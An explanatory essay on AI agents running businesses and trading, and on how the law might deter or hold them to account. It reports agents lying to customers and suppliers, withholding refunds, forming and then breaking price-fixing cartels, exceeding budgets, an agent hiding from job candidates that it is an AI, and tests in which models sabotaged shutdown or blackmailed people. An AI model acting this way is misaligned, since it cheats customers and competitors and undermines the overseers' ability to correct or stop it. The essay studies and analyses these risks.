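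This experiment included one person, who had no prior knowledge of the task, worked for five hours through the same text interface, and ended with $844.05. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs and o3-mini averaged $906.86, while seven other models did worse than the person. Sonnet was the best model but still unreliable, and its worst run ended at $476, below the starting balance. In its shortest run, Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept appearing. Backlund and Petersson think people's results would vary much less, which is plausible, but one participant can't show this.

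Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, according to the *Vending-Bench 2* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. No person has earned that in the test, so the estimate is a better guide to how much agents could improve than to how people would score. Other researchers have since built similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket, all scored mainly by how much money the agent makes over time.

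As models got better at the vending business, reports about them began to describe dishonesty more than confusion. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $8,017.59 in the year-long test, a record at the time, against $5,478.16 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* recounts that the model did so partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund and by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history. Futurism adds that it steered competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later in the simulation, and sold chocolate bars at a steep markup to rivals who had run short.

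Behavior did not follow a steady trend in later models. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better but made less money. Claude Fable 5, which came later, falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

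In July 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year, during which they could email each other. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, which would give each of them a margin of at least 65 cents. It waited for the others to agree and then undercut them by lowering its own price to $2.14.

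Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It also broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds in the competitive tests. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements.

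The most dishonest model made the most money in that test, but one contest between three models doesn't show that dishonesty raises profits. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won an earlier contest against Claude Opus 4.7 without lying to suppliers or denying refunds. The article relays a post by Sam Altman, who had a reason to publicize the result because his company makes GPT-5.5.

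There are two reasons for caution about all of these simulations. First, the year-long test instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, and few owners would seriously tell a shop manager to do that. Second, models sometimes work out that they are in a simulation. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* observes that a model can rationalise misconduct if it doesn't think real people will suffer. Its misconduct in a simulation may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat real customers, just as a person who lies in a board game might never cheat a customer. But if a model's honesty depends on whether it believes the customers are real, its owner has to worry that it will wrongly conclude that they aren't.

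### Real customers and real staff

Andon Labs has also run businesses outside the simulator. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with agents choosing the stock, prices and suppliers, and the machines had taken in more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 it took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, called it Andon Market, and put an agent named Luna in charge.

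Luna chose the products, commissioned a mural, advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and legal protection.

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own voice, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. The agent consults what it calls the Board when tools break or the strategy is unclear. An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and a full record of which decisions people made would be much stronger.

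The most troubling report from the shop is that Luna did not tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Human employers also hide awkward facts from applicants, such as high staff turnover or a coming merger, but only an AI interviewer can hide that it isn't human. The agents that misbehaved in simulations may have been play-acting, but Luna withheld this information from real people deciding whether to take a job.

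### Bargaining with unequal agents

An agent can also cost its principal money just by negotiating worse than the other side's agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget it was not supposed to exceed. They could haggle for up to 30 rounds.

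The baseline was a set of deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator. Compared with that baseline, weaker models got 7% to 14% less for the same goods when selling to DeepSeek-R1, and paid 1% to 2% more when buying from it. Sellers therefore lost more than buyers by using a weak agent, though even 2% is a lot of money on a purchase as large as a house.

Some agents also exceeded their limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to pay more than its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%. Larger and newer models generally went over budget much less often, but better negotiators were not always more reliable. OpenAI's o3, the strongest negotiator overall, exceeded the budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the much less capable GPT-4o-mini. Many of these breaches came in tests with deliberately impossible budgets, where the right response was to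 walk away.

Buyers' agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the loosest budget than with the tightest. Some revealed the budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. A human agent who did this when buying a car, with no rival bidder, would soon lose clients. Zhu and colleagues did not have people bargain over the same products, so their figures show only how far agents differ from one another.

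In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' actual belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them. In the market whose deals Anthropic honoured, the agents made 186 trades worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

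Anthropic ran three other versions of the market alongside this one. In two of them, it secretly gave each employee a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

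The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed. They rated their deals as fair as the others did, with averages of 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This was a friendly market among colleagues, and people may care little about three dollars. Clients of a mediocre human broker often can't tell either, but they can ask about the broker's reputation, while Anthropic's employees didn't know there were two kinds of agent.

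### Which failures would surprise an employer

Most of the agents' dishonesty would be familiar to anyone who has run a business. Buyers bluff about rival quotes, shops avoid paying refunds, and members of cartels undercut one another. Much of this behavior would be illegal whoever did it.

The agents' incompetence is stranger, because it appeared alongside skills that employers rarely see combined with such mistakes in people. One agent could track down an obscure chocolate milk but made up a bank account, and another could plan orders for months but contacted the FBI over a $2 fee. The code-sabotaging model in Betley and colleagues' experiment also had an unusual combination of traits. The made-up account also shows that not every false statement should be called deception. Claudius only lost payments by inventing it, whereas Opus 4.6 saved money through the false refund in the year-long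 test.

AI agents have been over-eager in two quite different ways. Claudius gave away stock because it was too keen to please customers, and checks on prices largely fixed that. Opus 5 withheld refunds from customers because it was too keen on its bank balance. An owner who looked only at profit would quickly notice the giveaways but might reward the withholding of refunds, which is the kind of problem the gaming model describes.

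Agents have clearly become more competent as models improved, but they have not become less deceptive. Agents that once forgot their orders can now run a simulated business for a year, and stronger models break budgets less often than the weakest ones. Early models may have seemed honest partly because they were too muddled to keep up a scheme such as a cartel. Ability doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Opus 4.8 lied less than the weaker Opus 4.6, and Fable 5 went back to lying a few weeks later. Developers' training choices probably account for much of the difference between releases.

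The models that behaved well gave different reasons for doing so. In the simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude, writing in its reasoning that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 also refused, but because collusion was "risky and probably against the rules", and it sometimes reasoned about what punishment the designers might have programmed into the simulation. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but if these accounts are roughly right, Opus 4.8 would be more likely to join a cartel once it concluded that nobody would punish it.

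## Whether an AI agent can be deterred or held to account

A model that stays out of a cartel because somebody might punish it is behaving, in a small way, as the law expects people to behave. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of that expectation in 1968. He treated crime as a decision in which a person weighs what she could gain against what she could lose. Let g be the gain from a wrong, p the probability that the authorities detect and punish it, and F the penalty. On average the offender pays p times F, so the wrong stops being worthwhile when

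p × F > g

Suppose a fund manager could make 10 million by trading on a tip, and the authorities catch one such trade in ten. A fine of 10 million has an expected cost of only 1 million, because she would pay it one time in ten. The fine has to exceed 100 million before she would lose money on average. If the authorities caught one trade in five, a fine of just over 50 million would be enough.

The formula assumes that she can pay. Someone who owns 5 million can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders, so her expected loss is at most 0.5 million, against a gain of 10 million. Even if the court also took back the 10 million, her expected loss would be only 1.5 million. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, credits the legal economist Steven Shavell with formalising this "judgment-proof problem", in which liability deters people only up to the value of what a court can seize.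 Pearson suggests that telling a ten-year-old that a mistake will cost $10 million may work no better than telling the child it will cost $10,000.

### What prison and a career add

This problem is much older than AI. Shareholders in a limited company can normally lose only what they put in, so a company that has 5 million and is owned and run by people has the same reason to risk the illegal trade as one run by software. Courts can sometimes hold the owners liable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, notes that owners may lose their protection if they knowingly put too little money into a company to cover its debts, or treat its assets as their own. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that a federal court in California found it could treat an organisation run on a blockchain as an ordinary partnership, which removed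 its members' limited liability.

The people inside a company may also refuse to make the trade. Suppose it would earn the company 10 million and its manager a 1 million bonus. If the authorities caught her, she would lose her licence and, with it, 15 million in future earnings. At a 10% detection rate, her expected loss is 1.5 million, more than the bonus, so she turns the trade down even though the company could expect to profit from it. Prison and disgrace would add to her loss, and neither depends on how much money the company has.

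The threat of punishment doesn't always deter people. Nick Leeson knew he could go to prison for hiding losses at Barings, but he hid them anyway. Becker's calculation probably describes a manager planning a fraud better than one who is already desperate to cover up a loss.

If an AI agent replaces the manager, the 15 million no longer counts, because the agent has no licence or future salary to lose. Only the company's own potential gains and losses still matter, and for a thinly funded company they favour the trade.

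### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

On 3 June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed companies that would need almost no people. According to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026), he used a Financial Times article to announce a legal category of "non-human corporations" operated by AI agents or robots, and compared its importance to the creation of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. AI Directory quotes him as writing that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required".

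The bill itself appears to be tamer, although accounts of it conflict. According to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*, an "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee its operations and would be liable for damage its AI causes. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the bill requires a human promoter with unlimited liability. But computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing AI agents to make up the whole board, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

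Article 14 makes the company liable for damage with its own assets. Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros que marcan referentes* objects that the article leaves open who controls those assets and who would face criminal charges. The article also does not reduce the judgment-proof problem, since a company with 5 million could still lose only 5 million.

Minuto Uno's *No hay imputación sin personas* reports that a judge and a prosecutor warned the Senate that without an identifiable human, the courts would have nobody to hold responsible for a fraud. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, promised that every automated company would need a responsible party, which could be a person or another legal entity, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). Allowing a legal entity would weaken the reform considerably, because one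 poorly funded company could then be the responsible party for another.

In September, more than 30 civil-society groups asked for the articles on automated companies to be removed and complained that the promised changes had still not appeared, according to C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas*. The bill has not become law, and the government left it off the eleven-item agenda for Congress's extraordinary sessions in December (Ámbito, *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más*, 2026).

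### Harari, Milei and Rajagopalan on punishing software

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the same newspaper on 8 June. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he argued that because software can't be imprisoned, an AI system might take risks or exploit loopholes that a human executive would avoid for fear of prison. In passages translated by La Nación (2026), he also called legal personality an all-purpose key to a country's financial, economic and political systems.

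Milei replied on 18 June in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). He accepted that courts cannot imprison an AI system, but pointed out that they cannot imprison a corporation either, and instead fine it, seize its assets or dissolve it. He argued that the same penalties could work on an AI-run company "if an AI agent values its own survival, continuity, or resources". He added that such an agent might be more cautious than a person, because it could calculate the consequences of its actions more precisely. He also said that people exploit loopholes too, and nobody abolishes corporations for that reason. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, reports that Milei's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, similarly told the Senate that there was no reason to think these companies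 would be less safe.

This is the parity objection again. Its weak point is that the law deters an ordinary corporation through the people who own and run it. When a court fines the corporation, the shareholders lose money and the directors may lose their jobs, so they change how it behaves. Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at the Mercatus Center in Virginia, makes this point more generally in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years the law has treated some non-humans as legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, she writes in a passage that Pearson quotes, "can act intelligently, but only humans respond to the incentives the law creates".

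Milei's claim depends on the word "if", which can go into Becker's formula. Let L be the amount a court can actually take, and let w be how much the agent cares about losing a unit of money compared with gaining one. The penalty deters the agent when

p × w × L > g

Suppose an agent can gain 10 million from misconduct, with a 10% chance of being caught (p) and 200 million to lose if it is (L). If it cares equally about gains and losses (w = 1), the expected loss of 20 million deters it. If w is 0.4, that loss counts for only 8 million, and the agent goes ahead. Governments can raise p by paying for investigators and L by requiring companies to hold more money. But w depends mostly on how developers trained the agent and what its owner told it to do, and if w is zero, no fine will deter it.

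There is some evidence that w can be above zero. Hadfield and Koh cite safety tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to switch it off. In the vending simulations, fear of punishment seemed to restrain Opus 4.8 but not Opus 5. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models' concern about things like shutdown was unreliable.

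The shutdown tests also point to a danger in Milei's argument. An agent that fears dissolution has a reason to obey the law, but it has the same reason to hide evidence or blackmail the official who could dissolve it. Human criminals face this temptation too, which is why witness intimidation is a crime. But it would be odd to make software fear dissolution just so that it can be deterred.

### Who should pay when an agent does harm

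Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to give victims somebody to sue. A government could require every agent to have a registered human or company that answers for the agent's actions. It could instead let the agent hold its own assets, so that victims could sue the agent and collect from those assets.

Registration puts the penalty on a person who has a career and savings to lose and who fears prison. It also doesn't require a theory of what motivates software. Its weakness is that the registered person may have had no way of knowing what the agent would do.

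Giving agents assets would help victims, because a fund of 50 million can compensate them whether or not the agent minds losing it. Deterring agents this way is harder. Salib and Goldstein (2026) nevertheless argue for giving AI systems the basic private rights that corporations have, including the rights to make contracts and hold property. In their game-theoretic models, humans and advanced AI systems would each do best under present law by disabling the other, even though conflict would badly harm both. With property rights, an AI system that profits from trading with people would have something to lose by attacking them.

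### Thin and thick identity

Both approaches require the authorities to know which agent did what. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 paper by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib hosted by the Institute for Law and AI, illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A man accepts his AI app's offer to speed up his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

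Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that would be needed to apply the law to AI agents. Thin identity links each action to a human who can answer for it. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Thick identity means identifying the agent itself, as a lasting unit with reasonably consistent goals, so that a penalty applies to whatever made the decision.

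Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is necessary but insufficient. If a Wal-Mart employee murdered several people, few of us would want a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have chosen and supervised him carefully, while he knew his own plans and could easily have stopped. The people who make and use AI agents may likewise take proper care and still fail to predict what an agent will do. They also can't check its every decision without losing most of the benefit of using one. In such cases, Arbel and colleagues argue, the law needs to influence the agent directly.

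The argument that penalties can deter AI agents doesn't depend on the agents being conscious or feeling anything. On this argument, an agent that pursues a goal will sometimes break the law if doing so helps, but a competent agent will refrain if the penalty would set the goal back by more than the offence would advance it. The penalty can be a fine because almost any long-term goal takes resources, above all computing power, which an agent needs to run. Pearson imagines an agent that wants only to read Proust all day. A fine would leave even that agent with less money for computing, and so less time to read.

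Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to give penalties a lasting target. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a party to lawsuits, but it could act only by presenting a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other agents. The manager would have reason to vet these agents, because one with different goals could spend the A-corp's money or get it into legal trouble. A-corps that vetted badly would tend to run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single actors with consistent goals, and that fines would influence them as they do ordinary firms.

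This is an ingenious answer to what to punish, but Becker's comparison of the gain with the expected penalty still applies. Competition removes A-corps that waste money, but an A-corp that makes 10 million from a fraud with an expected penalty of 1 million can expect to profit. If detection is poor, competition could favour A-corps that cheat. The argument also works best for agents with long-term goals. An agent set up to sell a warehouse of shoes by Friday has little use for computing power the following month, so a fine the following year may not deter it.

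Pearson's essay raises another difficulty, which it calls the incidence problem. A temporary combination of a model, some code and the information available to it makes the decision, but a legal entity pays the fine. Unless something ties the two together, the agent can abandon the entity once it gets into trouble. People also abandon failed companies, but they can't abandon their own bodies and criminal records.

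Arbel and colleagues report that the law professor Lynn LoPucki favours banning algorithms from running businesses because he thinks the arrangement would be useful mostly for crime. He also worries that such companies would move to whichever country regulated them least. Argentina's proposal makes that worry more concrete. Arbel told CNA that a welcoming law could give the country a "huge competitive advantage", and suggested that the bill require agents to carry a digital ID.

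### Offences that depend on intent

Even when authorities know which agent acted and who owns it, they may be unable to show that anyone committed an offence. Fraud generally requires an intention to deceive, or at least a reckless disregard for the truth. Pablo Serdán, an Argentine lawyer, told Letra P that criminal law punishes intent, so there is no crime without it.

American law on spoofing shows how much can depend on a trader's intention. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to make other traders think that prices are about to move. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so intention is what distinguishes spoofing from ordinary trading. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a commodities trader who had used software to place such orders. The programmer who wrote the software testified about what Coscia had asked him to build.

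Suppose trustees tell an AI agent to earn a good return, and it learns from experience that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable. Other traders lose as much as they did to Coscia, but there may be no one to convict, because the trustees never meant to mislead anyone, no programmer told the agent to, and courts don't treat software as having a guilty mind. Arbel and colleagues mention an experiment by David Byrd in which trading agents developed a scheme to push up a share price and then sell, although nobody had asked them to.

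Legislators can respond by basing liability on conduct instead of state of mind. Britain's civil rules on market abuse already largely do this, because regulators can act against a trade that gives a false or misleading signal without proving that the trader meant to mislead. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI agents as risky agents without intentions, would hold them to objective standards of behaviour and make the people who design and deploy them responsible for meeting those standards. But a purely objective rule may catch honest behaviour, such as a pension fund moving the price by selling a large holding for good reasons.

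An AI agent may in some ways leave better evidence of its purpose than a person. A human trader rarely writes down that she is about to lie to her manager, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in the insider-trading experiment. Such records can mislead, and they help investigators only if firms keep them. Regulators could require firms to keep them, which would probably also raise p in Becker's formula.

### Making a named manager responsible

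Britain has another way around the problem of intent. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, financial firms must name a senior manager responsible for each important part of the business. When the firm breaks the rules in her area, regulators can take action against her personally if they can show that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. They don't have to show that she intended the breach or even knew of it.

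A case involving ordinary software suggests how people might be held to account for what AI agents do. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank properly supervised its technology supplier. He hadn't written the software, and the regulator didn't have to show that the software intended any harm.

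A manager in charge of an AI trading agent could face the same kind of penalty if she skipped testing or ignored warnings. This restores much of the deterrence lost when the agent replaced the fund manager, since the senior manager has a career to lose. But it is much less clear which steps are reasonable when an agent's behaviour changes with the wording of a request. If the standard is low, she can avoid a penalty by buying a well-known product and filing the supplier's test results. If it is very high, she may be blamed for something she could not have prevented, and careful people will avoid the job.

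The regime also covers only financial firms, so it makes no senior manager accountable for the betting bot that the Calgary hydrologist built. But he owns the bot, is easy to find, and has savings that a court can seize.

### How much of the gap the law can close

An AI agent differs in kind from a human manager because it has nothing to lose, and existing penalties rely on the decision-maker having something to lose. If the agent's owner is solvent, though, the law can achieve much of the same effect by making the owner pay for the harm the agent causes, whether or not the owner was at fault.

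Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of doing 40 million of damage to outsiders, and a yearly test costing 1 million would remove the risk. An owner that has to pay for all the damage expects to lose 2 million a year, so it pays for the test. An owner with only 5 million to lose expects to lose 0.25 million a year, so it skips the test. Requiring the second owner to hold more capital, or to buy insurance priced according to how well it tests its agents, would give it a reason to test too. These requirements don't depend on the agent fearing anything or on anyone proving intent. They would also help with a reckless human manager, so here AI agents and human managers differ in degree.

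Capital requirements and financial penalties have limits. Pearson notes that capital requirements act like a tax and, if too high, can push business towards less regulated firms. Penalties also come after the harm, which is one reason exchanges halt trading in a crash instead of relying on fines. Even a well-funded owner can't prevent a failure that no available test would reveal, although the prospect of paying for it might persuade the owner to give the agent less freedom.

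Agents are harder to hold to account when no one can find an owner. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, there was an obvious company to sue. Pearson considers "untethered" agents, which might arise because someone releases one deliberately, an owner dies, or a chain of agents creating other agents grows too long to trace. Rajagopalan suggests treating an unregistered agent like a ship without a flag, which every law-abiding provider of computing power could refuse to serve. Pearson thinks this would make it harder to operate outside the law, but would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. The others could use stolen credentials or private hardware, or pay a person to act as a front. The authorities could switch off such an agent if they found it, but that prospect would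 not deter an agent that didn't care whether it kept running.

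## What happens when many AI agents respond alike

Fines and licences deal with individual wrongdoers, but a market can also break down because many people make the same reasonable decision at once. If a thousand fund managers each sell a few shares after a bad headline, they can cause a crash that none of them wanted. AI agents could make this more likely because firms can run a thousand copies of one model, which they can't do with a human manager.

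### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose N managers each estimate what a company is worth. Let σ² be the variance of one manager's error, which measures how widely it tends to stray, and let ρ be the correlation between any two managers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the managers' average error is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding managers shrinks only the second term. With 1,000 managers and σ = 1, the variance is 0.001 if ρ is 0, because the managers' errors largely cancel out. If ρ is 0.2, the variance is about 0.2, or 200 times as large, and even a million managers would barely reduce it. At that correlation, 1,000 managers are about as useful as five independent ones. A market price roughly averages many traders' opinions, so independent errors largely cancel out, but shared errors move the price.

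Nobody has measured ρ for AI agents that manage real money. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, where they gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared the rest. The remaining trades had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies a ρ of roughly one half.

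Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to ρ, so buying models from different companies may not reduce it. The correlation rose with the models' general ability, so two strong models from rival companies tended to be more alike than two weak ones from the same company. The evidence is thin, since seven models make only 21 pairs and one unusual model affects six of them. Human managers' errors are correlated too, because they read the same news and took similar courses, but Ross and colleagues did not test people, so the experiment can't show whether the models' errors are more correlated than the managers'.

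AI agents that respond alike do no harm when their shared judgement is right. Ross and colleagues ran a simulated market in which they replaced random traders with language models. The more they replaced, the more closely the price followed the asset's true value. They then showed every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured obedience. Human traders might well have sold too if eight analysts had told them the same thing.

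### Feedback and speed

The formula describes a single moment, but trades also affect later trades. When a fall in price makes some traders sell, their sales push the price down again. Suppose each fall causes a further fall κ times as large. An initial fall of 1% then grows to a total of 1/(1 − κ)%, which is 2% if κ is 0.5 and 5% if κ is 0.8. If κ is 1 or more, the fall continues until something else stops it.

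In a harmless example from 2011, two Amazon booksellers' software raised the prices of *The Making of a Fly*, a book about fruit-fly genetics and development, until the higher one peaked at $23,698,655.93 and somebody stepped in. The biologist Michael Eisen had noticed that both sellers were asking more than $1 million. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software set its own at about 1.2706 times the first's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.27. At that rate, a $100 book costs more than $23 million after 52 rounds.

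Each rule made some sense by itself. One seller wanted to be slightly cheaper, and Eisen guessed that the other didn't own a copy and needed a margin to buy one if an order came in. Two human shopkeepers could have started with the same rules, but they would surely have noticed that the price was absurd long before it reached a million dollars, and a current language model probably would too. The booksellers' programs changed their prices about once a day, so people had weeks to notice. Programs that repriced every second would have gone through 52 rounds in under a minute.

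People and programs together caused the much more serious flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the official American investigation, a mutual fund company decided to sell stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall. A person chose a program that would sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the futures and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Many automated traders and some people then stopped trading. The crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, as Ross and colleagues note. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

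None of these programs was an AI agent in today's sense, and a person had chosen the setting that caused much of the damage. A London trader later admitted to placing deceptive orders that day. But the worst of the fall happened too quickly for officials to meet about it.

People have also caused crashes with much less help from computers. On 19 October 1987, American shares lost more than a fifth of their value. Before the crash, institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026). This strategy used formulas to limit losses by selling as prices fell. It could protect one investor but failed when many tried to sell at once.

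Bank runs are even older and can happen without anyone following a formula. A depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, even if she thinks the bank is sound. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Many of them knew one another and were exchanging messages about the bank. Officials closed it the next morning. People can already panic quickly and in large numbers, so AI agents would make matters worse only if they were more alike or faster than people.

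### A run on an investment fund

A run is a hard test for an AI agent because the right decision depends on what everyone else does. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, put two kinds of AI investor through one. Fifty investors hold equal shares in a fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to take their money out now or wait. An investor who leaves gets 1. To pay her, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because hurried sales fetch poor prices, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors leave, each of those who stay gets

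2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the strength of the economy.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, exactly 1 if 20 others leave, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. An investor should therefore stay only if she expects fewer than 20 others to leave. When θ is below 0.5, she should leave whatever the others do, and when it is above about 0.77, she should stay whatever they do. Between those values, whether a run happens depends on whether investors expect one.

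The first kind of AI investor used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It starts without being given the rules and keeps a running estimate of what each choice pays. After every round, it moves the estimate for the choice it made a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Early in training it often chooses at random to learn, and it does so less as training continues. These investors coordinated well when the fund's return was certain. They all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher.

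Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default. θ became the probability that the fund's investments pay off, and if they fail, the investors who stayed get nothing. This doesn't change the average payoff, so investors who care only about averages should behave as before. Instead, the Q-learning investors all left even at values of θ where each would have done better by staying, whatever the others did.

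They did this because of how they learn from bad luck. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays, but the fund defaults one time in five. Each default cuts an investor's estimate of what staying pays by a tenth, so five in a row would take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from leaving. The chance that any given five rounds all end in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate drops below 1, the investor takes the safe payoff and rarely tries staying again, so it seldom corrects its estimate. Its departure also reduces what the remaining investors earn, which lowers their estimates too. In the simulations at θ = 0.8, investors first learned to stay and then, unless they learned very slowly, gradually shifted into a run.

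Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Similarly, Malmendier and Nagel found in 2011 that people who had lived through poor stock-market returns were less willing to hold shares. But unlike a Q-learning investor, a person can read a fund's accounts and reconsider. The effect also depends on how bad the losses are. Runs became less common when Anand and colleagues let investors recover part of their money after a default while keeping the average return the same.

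The second kind of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received the rules in writing and reasoned about them. Adding default risk made almost no difference to it, because it worked out the average payoff and compared that with 1. When the economy was strong, no language-model investor left. At middling values of θ, where the right choice depended on the others, some left and some stayed. Their written reasoning at θ = 0.55 shows that the investors that stayed assumed the others would too, because that would leave everyone better off. Those that left either assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or leave, or prepared for the worst.

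All 30 were copies of one model with the same instructions, and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the model still led the copies to reason differently. Copies of one model can therefore have a ρ well below 1, at least when the problem has more than one defensible answer. This makes a complete run on the fund less likely, but it also makes the fund's cash needs hard to predict.

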